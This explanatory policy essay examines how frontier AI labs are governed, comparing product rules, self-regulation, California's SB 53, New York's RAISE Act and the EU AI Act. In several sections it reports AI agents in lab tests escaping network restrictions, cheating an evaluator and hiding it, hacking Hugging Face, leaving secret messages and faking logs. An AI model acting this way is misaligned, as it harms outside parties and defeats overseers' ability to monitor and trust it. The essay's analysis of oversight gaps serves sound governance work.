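# Governing frontier AI labs: the limits of regulation and private ordering, and what enforceable internal safeguards would require

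## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. Their governance consists of the laws, contracts and internal rules that determine what they may do and who can stop them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private companies largely decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves.

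Government rules for AI have mostly covered products, and the labs have written rules for themselves. A third group of proposals is based on the view that neither is enough, because product rules miss many important decisions and a company can drop its own rules when they become burdensome. These proposals call for safeguards inside the company that the company cannot remove. People disagree about whether such safeguards are possible and whether they would differ from ordinary regulation.

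### From research idea to public release

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from Anthropic, shows where the decisions are made. They are easier to trace for this model than for most because Anthropic published a long system card, the technical report that a lab issues about a new model.

A model begins as a research idea that competes with others for computing power. Researchers propose a design, a data mixture and a training method, and the company's leaders decide which proposals to fund. Outsiders see less of this stage than of any other, and no US regulator has to approve the choice.

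Anthropic says it first trained Mythos Preview on a proprietary mix of public web data, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then trained the model further to behave in line with the company's "constitution", a document on how Anthropic wants the model to act. Staff tested snapshots of the model from various points in training, and used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some of the risk tests. Outside groups, including government bodies, also ran tests at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment. The company notes that this assessment also bears on whether to continue a training run.

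Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own model for its own work. Because early signs in training had worried it, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review for the first time before letting staff use the model widely. The reviewers were looking for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends, and were concerned that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic set the length of the review, ran it and judged the result. One day is a short review for a model whose hacking skills the company would soon consider too dangerous for general sale.

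*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used inside a lab often runs with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers use. It may be able to change the company's code or launch new training runs. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A lab's internal choices therefore affect what the public gets later, and when.

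Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic limited the release to defensive security work, and about 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It is less clear who made that decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the last word on how a model's abilities affect the company's risk analysis. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within Anthropic's structure, must also approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on how much risk the company adds to what already exists. But Anthropic attributes the decision to hold the model back only to "we", and a footnote adds that the company's written safety policy did not require this choice,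 so the restraint was discretionary.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. The decision was again the company's, made after US and British government testers and private groups had spent weeks trying to break those safeguards. Days later the US government intervened with an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related, restricted model Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for every customer to comply. Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government let access resume on 1 July.

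That order is the only time in this history that anyone outside Anthropic stopped anything. It came after the model's public release, and more than three months after staff had begun using an early version of the model's predecessor. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so government power did extend inside the company, but it applied to them because of their nationality, regardless of what they were using the model for.

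### The terms

Product regulation means legal rules that apply to a model or system when a company sells or releases it, or when people use it. Crash standards for cars are a familiar example. A manufacturer may build and test whatever it likes, but a car must meet the standards before it goes on sale. A good deal of AI law has this form, such as rules against deceptive AI-generated election videos. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills of all kinds in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law (*Mapping AI Policy*).

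Private ordering covers the rules that companies make for themselves through charters, contracts, policies and industry agreements. The house rules of a tennis club are a simple example. A member who breaks them may lose their membership, but the members wrote the rules and can change them at the next annual meeting.

A voluntary commitment is weaker because it is a public promise that no outside party can legally compel the company to keep. For example, a supermarket might pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain year. If it misses that deadline, shoppers can complain or shop elsewhere.

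A frontier safety framework is a lab's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's version is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework". Such policies raise the question of who can overrule them when a lab is under commercial pressure.

A duty is enforceable only when someone other than the party it binds can both detect a breach and compel a remedy. If a landlord wrongly keeps a deposit, for example, the tenant knows the money has not been returned and can ask a court to order its return. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a slightly fuller test for accountability from political theory, which it takes from the scholar Mark Bovens. Under this test, outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification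 and impose consequences.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The first premise of the case for safeguards inside the company refers to upstream decisions. These are choices a lab makes before or apart from selling a product, such as what to train, how to test it or how to use it internally.

1. Upstream decisions settle much of the risk from frontier AI.
2. Product regulation attaches too late to affect those decisions, or attaches to the wrong thing.
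3. Private ordering reaches those decisions, but the people it binds can change it.
4. A safeguard must therefore sit where the lab makes its decisions, and the decision-makers must not have the power to remove it.

The conclusion is the "third pathway", meaning safeguards that are internal to the lab but enforceable against it. The term covers a family of proposals and is not specific to one author. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), for instance, places its model between rule by governments that lack technical skill and rule by private actors without democratic constraints. Other proposals work through company charters, contracts or resident inspectors.

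An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives the first premise its best support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. No sale or release played any part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The decisions that mattered were how to isolate the tests and how seriously to take unusual traffic. *Who Can Say No?* describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and its examples of earlier ones include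 which incidents a lab classes as minor.

The premise is rightly limited to "much" of the risk, because what criminals do with a public model depends heavily on the release itself and on the safeguards that ship with it. For Mythos Preview, a great deal of the protection came from the late decision about whom to give the model to.

On timing, Kwon and Casper trace the weakness of current rules to three assumptions carried over from markets for ordinary goods: that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from outside use, and that duties start when a product enters the market. None of these fits a model that staff use for months while they keep modifying it. An essay in Lawfare adds two difficulties that would remain even if a regulator had full access to a lab. AI changes faster than statutes do, and if the companies' own warnings are right, some of the harms would be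 irreversible, so penalties after the event would come too late.

The claim that labs can rewrite their own rules needs little argument, because they publish the rewrites. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. One small change shows how this works. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer tests, which may well be true. Still, the party that missed the deadline was the party that moved it. Amendments can also tighten a policy: in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. The weakness is that no outsider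 can block an amendment that goes the other way. Rost, who compared six ways of governing AI, gave the labs' voluntary commitments the lowest of four grades for accountability, "failing", since the labs write the commitments, run the tests and interpret the results. (The grades are one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges.)

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which also has the least evidence behind it. The premise requires two things. One is stop authority, the power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release, as opposed to the power to advise against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this difference and say that independent evaluators today can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The other is entrenchment, the protection of a rule against amendment or removal by those it binds. A lab could easily have either one alone. For example, a safety officer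 who has a real veto but whom the chief executive can dismiss has stop authority without entrenchment.

### Two doubts

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth does not strictly follow. If legal duties attach too late, a legislature can move them earlier, and some have. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose entity-based regulation, in which legal rules depend on the kind of company the developer is and cover its conduct as a whole. Such rules might apply to companies that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, and could cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as sabotage by insiders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks, and Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as probably covering most internal use too. Law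 can therefore reach upstream decisions, so the second premise holds only as a claim about the limits of existing law. That claim has some support, since Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, the two state laws gave regulators summaries written by the companies and no independent means of checking them.

The word "enforceable" raises a different problem. If someone outside the company must be able to compel a remedy, they will usually need a court or a regulator in the end, and an internal safeguard backed by a court looks a lot like regulation. The scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose follows this pattern. It starts with publication, which one lab can do alone, then adds a contract that gives an outsider the power to order a halt, and ends with a law that makes the arrangement permanent.

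Defenders of the third pathway can reply that it matters who writes the rule and who applies it. Courts enforce contracts whose terms no legislature drafted. A statute can require a lab to have an officer with stop authority and let that officer, who knows the models, decide when to use it. This reply seems right, but it makes the third pathway one way of using law rather than an alternative to it. The open question is then how much of the safeguard the state has to write.

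### The position in December 2026

The law is a patchwork. California and New York have statutes aimed at frontier developers. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. After the November elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as only a possibility, although Democrats are due to hold both chambers from January. Federal oversight before release depends largely on the labs' consent. An executive order lets developers offer the government early access to their models for evaluation (BBB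 National Programs, *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, 2026). President Trump told reporters that a voluntary White House accord of 29 September is "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies disagree about what should come next. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic has asked for a new agency with the power to block a release, OpenAI has not said whether the government's testing body should have that power, and Meta opposes any review before release.

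## What rules on products can and cannot reach

Every law has a regulatory trigger, the fact that makes it apply. The trigger for a drink-driving law is driving, so the law does not apply to someone who has been drinking until they start the car. Product rules for AI mostly rely on one of three triggers: what someone uses a system for, some measurable property of the model, or the act of placing the model on the market. A law does not cover what a lab does before that law's trigger, however much it affects the product.

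A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how a use trigger works. It would have made developers, distributors and business users of AI write impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this covers far too much. A small firm that advertises a vacancy on social media is arguably using an algorithm to decide who sees the advert, so it might need an assessment.

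The larger difficulty with frontier labs is that some dangers arise long before anyone uses the product. If a model tends to deceive people, it probably learned to do so in training, and a customer can do little to detect or correct it. A rule triggered by use can still cover a lab's own conduct if the legislature anticipated that use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a lab that uses its model to make money on the financial markets.

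A rule triggered by a model's properties applies whatever anyone does with the model, so in principle it can apply before the model is sold. Legislators then need a property that officials can measure and that is related to danger. A rule triggered by putting the model on the market is easier to administer because a sale is visible, but it applies late.

### Why training compute tracks danger poorly

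Legislators usually decide which models to regulate by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Because computing gets cheaper every year, ordinary models would eventually have crossed a fixed threshold, so a later amendment added a second condition, that the computing for the training run cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

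No research showed that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The figure was a rough way of singling out the generation after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses proxies, such as a minimum drinking age for maturity, but they object that this one stopped tracking capability almost immediately. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, in the month of the veto, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, which did significantly better than any other frontier model of the time. The bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

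The o1 model gave better answers when it had more computing power and time to work on them. This additional computation, called inference compute, isn't counted in a model's training compute. The same trained model may be mediocre when it works for a second and highly capable when it works for an hour, but a threshold based on training compute classifies it the same way in both cases.

Even the training total is hard to define. Suppose a lab spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 3 × 10^25 on generating training data for it with an older model. The model is under SB 1047's threshold if only the first figure counts, but over it if both count, because the total is then 1.2 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that might keep learning after release. A company that wants to stay below a threshold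 has a strong incentive to choose the accounting method that gives a lower total.

Those models are now two years old, but laws still use compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models on other criteria, which in principle addresses the o1-mini problem. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, kept 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model. The US executive order of June 2026 replaces compute with a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

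Ball and Ramakrishnan had advised against triggers that refer directly to dangerous abilities, partly because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The order partly addresses this concern by making government agencies responsible for the benchmark. But nobody can run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet. A lab knows its compute budget in advance, so a compute threshold, despite its faults, could make a law apply before training starts.

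### The scope of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses all three triggers, but the market limits its reach. Under Article 2(1)(a) (*Article 2 Scope*), the Act applies to anyone, wherever they are based, who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market or puts a system into service there. A model is the trained network, and a system is a usable product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but the article uses the phrase only for systems.

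Two exclusions in the Act protect research. Article 2(6), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A lab could not easily claim this exemption for an assistant that also writes code for the lab's commercial products. Article 2(8) is broader and exempts all research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given in *Article 2 Scope*, also excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping.

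The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But an accidental escape from a closed test is hard to classify as such testing, because the lab did not set out to test anything in the real world. The Act does impose one duty that can arise during training. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold.

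Internal use is the hardest case. Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that a provider places its model on the market when it integrates the model into its own system and puts that system into service, and that the exception for internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. By that reasoning, a lab whose staff in Dublin use a coding agent built on an unreleased frontier model already has duties under the Act.

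The reasoning has two weak points. It relies on a recital, which explains a law without creating duties, and on the Commission's answer, which is only guidance. The operative text also refers to the Union, and most frontier labs do most of their internal work in California. Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, reads the Article 2(8) exemption as ending at the first deployment, internal or external, though it still finds uncertainties about general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper's view that the Act probably covers most internal use is reasonable, but a lab would have grounds to dispute it.

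The table below follows a hypothetical model from a Californian lab. The lab trains it with 3 × 10^26 operations, lets its staff use it for three months, and then sells it in Europe and the United States. The table leaves out laws that regulate the developer itself.

| Stage | EU AI Act | US federal product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design and data | Exempt as research and development | None |
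| Training | Exempt, apart from the duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold | None |
| Testing in a closed environment | Exempt | None |
| Use by the lab's own staff | Disputed; the case for coverage is better if they work in the EU | None |
| Preview for selected customers | Applies once the lab supplies the model in the EU | Voluntary: the lab may first give the government up to 30 days' access |
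| General release | Duties to document and evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | No licence, but the government may impose export controls |
| A customer's use of it to screen job applicants | Separate duties for the supplier and the user of the recruitment system | No AI-specific rule; ordinary employment law applies |

Nearly all the firm rules are in the last three rows, but some EU duties also affect earlier stages. A lab that must document a model when it sells it has to keep records during training, and the Code of Practice sets out what the largest developers should do during development. These duties affect the earlier stages only if the lab eventually places the model on the European market.

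### The OpenAI incident

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, fell in the third row of that table. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

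Accounts differ on how the loss of control was discovered, but in neither did a regulator discover it. The complaint, citing OpenAI's claim, states that the company learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay the UN panel's account, which attributes the discovery to the July audit. Both may be true if Hugging Face contacted OpenAI before the audit or helped to prompt it.

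Other labs had similar incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Meta also disclosed a breakout.

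California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. It is uncertain how much that bill would have helped, because its duty of care concerned mass casualties and damage above $500 million, and the attack fell far short of both.

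OpenAI then asked for a stricter law, proposing on 21 August that SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation and that developers be required to monitor them for serious incidents. In doing so, it conceded that the law applied too late. Constantin points out, however, that the company had once opposed SB 53 and that its proposed definition of an incident was narrow, covering only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

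The security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack also proved insufficient. In September, the company paused training for a second time after agents again escaped a test environment, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

Legal consequences came from older and more general law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November the state sued. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for assuring the public that its testing was secure, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state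 also alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it has worked constructively with the office.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and repayment of money that others lost. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. The order to change practices therefore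 matters most, and it would apply to how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

This case supports the second premise as far as product rules go, because there was no product for them to apply to. It gives less support to the idea that law in general cannot reach a training environment, since a state court may soon be supervising one. But the suit came about four months after the attack, and the allegations are unproven. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI had promised. A lab that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground, which unfortunately gives labs a reason to promise less. Federal criminal law also fits the case awkwardly. The June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main computer-crime statute punishes intentional access, and no human directed the agents' individual steps.

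### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview tests the premise differently because it concerned release, the point where product rules normally apply. The access programme, Project Glasswing, came with $100 million to help the selected organisations fix weaknesses that such a model could exploit. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no regulator had the authority to demand the restriction and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely.

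Just Security wrote that in April. The export-control order of June qualifies the second half, although that order relied on trade law and came only after a release. In Europe, the AI Act already required providers to reduce systemic risks, but regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Just Security adds that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how much reduction is enough or how to measure it. A company could have released Mythos widely, described its safeguards and argued that it had complied.

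A legislature could have closed this gap in time by writing a rule for exactly this decision, with a standard and a regulator to apply it, but Congress had not done so. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but Just Security notes that California and New York gave regulators no power to halt a deployment. The Mythos case is better evidence that governments had left product regulation unfinished than that it cannot work.

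Even a good rule on access would not have covered Anthropic's own staff, who had been using an early version of Mythos since February, and it would not have kept out unauthorised users. Within weeks of the announcement, such users had reportedly got into Mythos and other Anthropic models, so the protection depended on the company's security as well as on its list of approved customers.

### Gates before release

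A release gate is a review that a model must pass before its public release. The United States now has something close to one under the executive order of 2 June 2026, although the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer is then supposed to release the model first to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in the order for companies that stay out, but they warn that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

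The export-control order on Fable 5 came ten days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order changed what "voluntary" meant. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. Axios reported that by 8 July the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of this president, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company is not making a free choice in any ordinary sense when it drops a planned launch at the request of officials who forced a rival's product offline two weeks earlier.

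So the gate has some force but very little legal basis. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret approvals to reward friendly companies and punish others. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Just Security proposes a mandatory version, in which a regulator would test each powerful model before release and could order a pause if its capabilities crossed thresholds set in advance. The regulator would step in only when the developer wanted to make the model broadly available, and would not interfere with training, testing or refining, which the essay presents as an advantage. This limit would make the scheme easier to pass, but the scheme would not cover any of the decisions that mattered in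 the Hugging Face attack. The essay also suggests that governments could license training runs above a certain amount of compute. Licensing would apply much earlier, but it would bring back all the problems of counting operations.

A review of a single version also goes out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that governments approve drugs one at a time because a drug cannot, in most circumstances, become riskier after it leaves the factory. Governments supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI models are more like a bank's products, because their safety depends on monitoring and security that the developer must maintain after release.

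### Planning for the gate

Defenders of release gates can answer the charge that gates come too late by arguing that a lab that expects a strict review will prepare for it while still designing and training the model. There are already signs of this. Levi and colleagues advise developers to start assessing their models' hacking abilities internally, arrange security clearances for staff, and allow for 30 days of government access in their timetables. The outside testing before Fable 5's release fits the same pattern. A release gate can change what a lab builds if the lab wants to sell the model and knows roughly what the reviewers are looking for.

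Neither condition always holds. A lab may gain more from using a model for its own research than from selling it, and a model used only internally never goes through the gate. A stricter gate makes keeping a model internal more attractive. As for the examiners, the benchmark in the June order and the framework are both secret, so a lab can more easily plan around the wishes of particular officials than around a standard. Publishing them would solve much of this problem, though a government may have good reason to keep a detailed hacking benchmark secret.

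Labs also prepare only for what a review examines. The government was considering GPT-5.6 between late June and early July, while the trouble in OpenAI's own tests was under way. The order's terms cover what a model can do and who receives it, but not how a lab isolates its experiments, so OpenAI could satisfy the reviewers without fixing the flaw that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Better rules could also let reviewers block a release unless the developer showed that it had contained its tests properly. Labs would then have a commercial reason to contain them from the beginning. This would be an improvement, but the penalty would still be the loss of a future sale, imposed after any damage to outsiders. The reviewers would also depend on the lab's records to learn what had gone wrong, and even OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand their own. To find such a problem while it is happening,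 someone needs a duty or a right to look inside the lab before there is anything to release. That requires either a law that applies to the developer or an examiner with access to its work.

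## Laws that regulate the developer rather than the product

The most serious objection to the second premise is that a law regulating the company can apply before there is a product. Whether such laws also remove the need for safeguards inside the lab depends on what they require and who can check that the lab complies.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation that would apply to companies whose annual spending exceeds a threshold. They estimate that only five to ten US companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator could therefore identify most of them without counting the operations in any one training run.

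The advantage of regulating the developer grows if AI takes over much of AI research. If a lab's largest model discovers a more efficient design, the lab could use it to train a small but very capable successor that might fall below a compute threshold. Lawyers would then have to argue about whether the successor should count anyway because a regulated model designed it. A spending trigger avoids this dispute because it covers the lab itself.

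The duties could cover, for example, how a lab guards its secret algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. They think that, for now, such a law should mainly help the government and the public understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties appear.

Spending is still only a proxy for frontier capability. A law triggered by spending would miss a company that got frontier results on a small budget and cover a large company that spent heavily on mediocre AI. Light duties would do the large company little harm. Missing the low-budget company is the bigger worry, though a limited one as long as frontier models cost as much as Ball and Ramakrishnan say.

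### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets thresholds for both the model and the company. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it can apply from the start of a training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Because this threshold measures revenue rather than spending, a start-up with billions from investors and few customers would escape the strictest duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

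A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) before release, and how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. These requirements cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a largely unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.

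SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company can change it without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new model, but the Act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a lab could use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

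Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act's wording helps explain why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

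That comes close to what happened. According to Mission Local, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But under the law, deception counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state's position is easier to defend by arguing that the attack did not show enough added risk of catastrophe, but that is a matter of judgement, and a stricter official might have decided otherwise.

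Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

Violations are also hard to detect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general, Rob Bonta,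 has been adding some expertise to his staff. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was setting up an AI accountability programme.

### Following a policy and having a good one

Laws on frontier labs can impose a compliance duty, which requires a lab to follow the policy it wrote, or an adequacy duty, which requires it to have a good enough policy. Similarly, a city could require restaurants to follow whatever cleaning schedule they post, or it could require their kitchens to be clean. A restaurant that promised to mop once a month could meet the posted-schedule rule and still make its customers ill.

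SB 53 imposes a compliance duty. It specifies which topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch". The phrase "due care" appears in the legislature's opening findings, but the operative sections contain no general duty to take it. Brookings therefore overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Brookings more accurately observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do.

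The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act imposed an adequacy duty, barring developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that duty out, according to *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026). The final text copies SB 53 in many places, but it also creates a state office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, without a new statute. That power does not obviously extend to demanding better safeguards.

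The EU comes closest to requiring adequate safeguards, through the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes several of the Code's minimum standards. A signatory's security must at least protect against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except for models similar to or safer than existing ones, and recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model.

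Many of the Code's other standards use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The Commission can cite these standards to reject a poor policy, but a lab can dispute what the words mean.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
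| Main threshold | 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | 10^25 operations, for models on the EU market |
| Must the lab follow its own policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it relies on the Code to comply with the AI Act |
| Must the policy be good enough? | No; it must only cover set topics | No, but it must give more detail than in California | Partly, through minimum standards and tests of adequacy |
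| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
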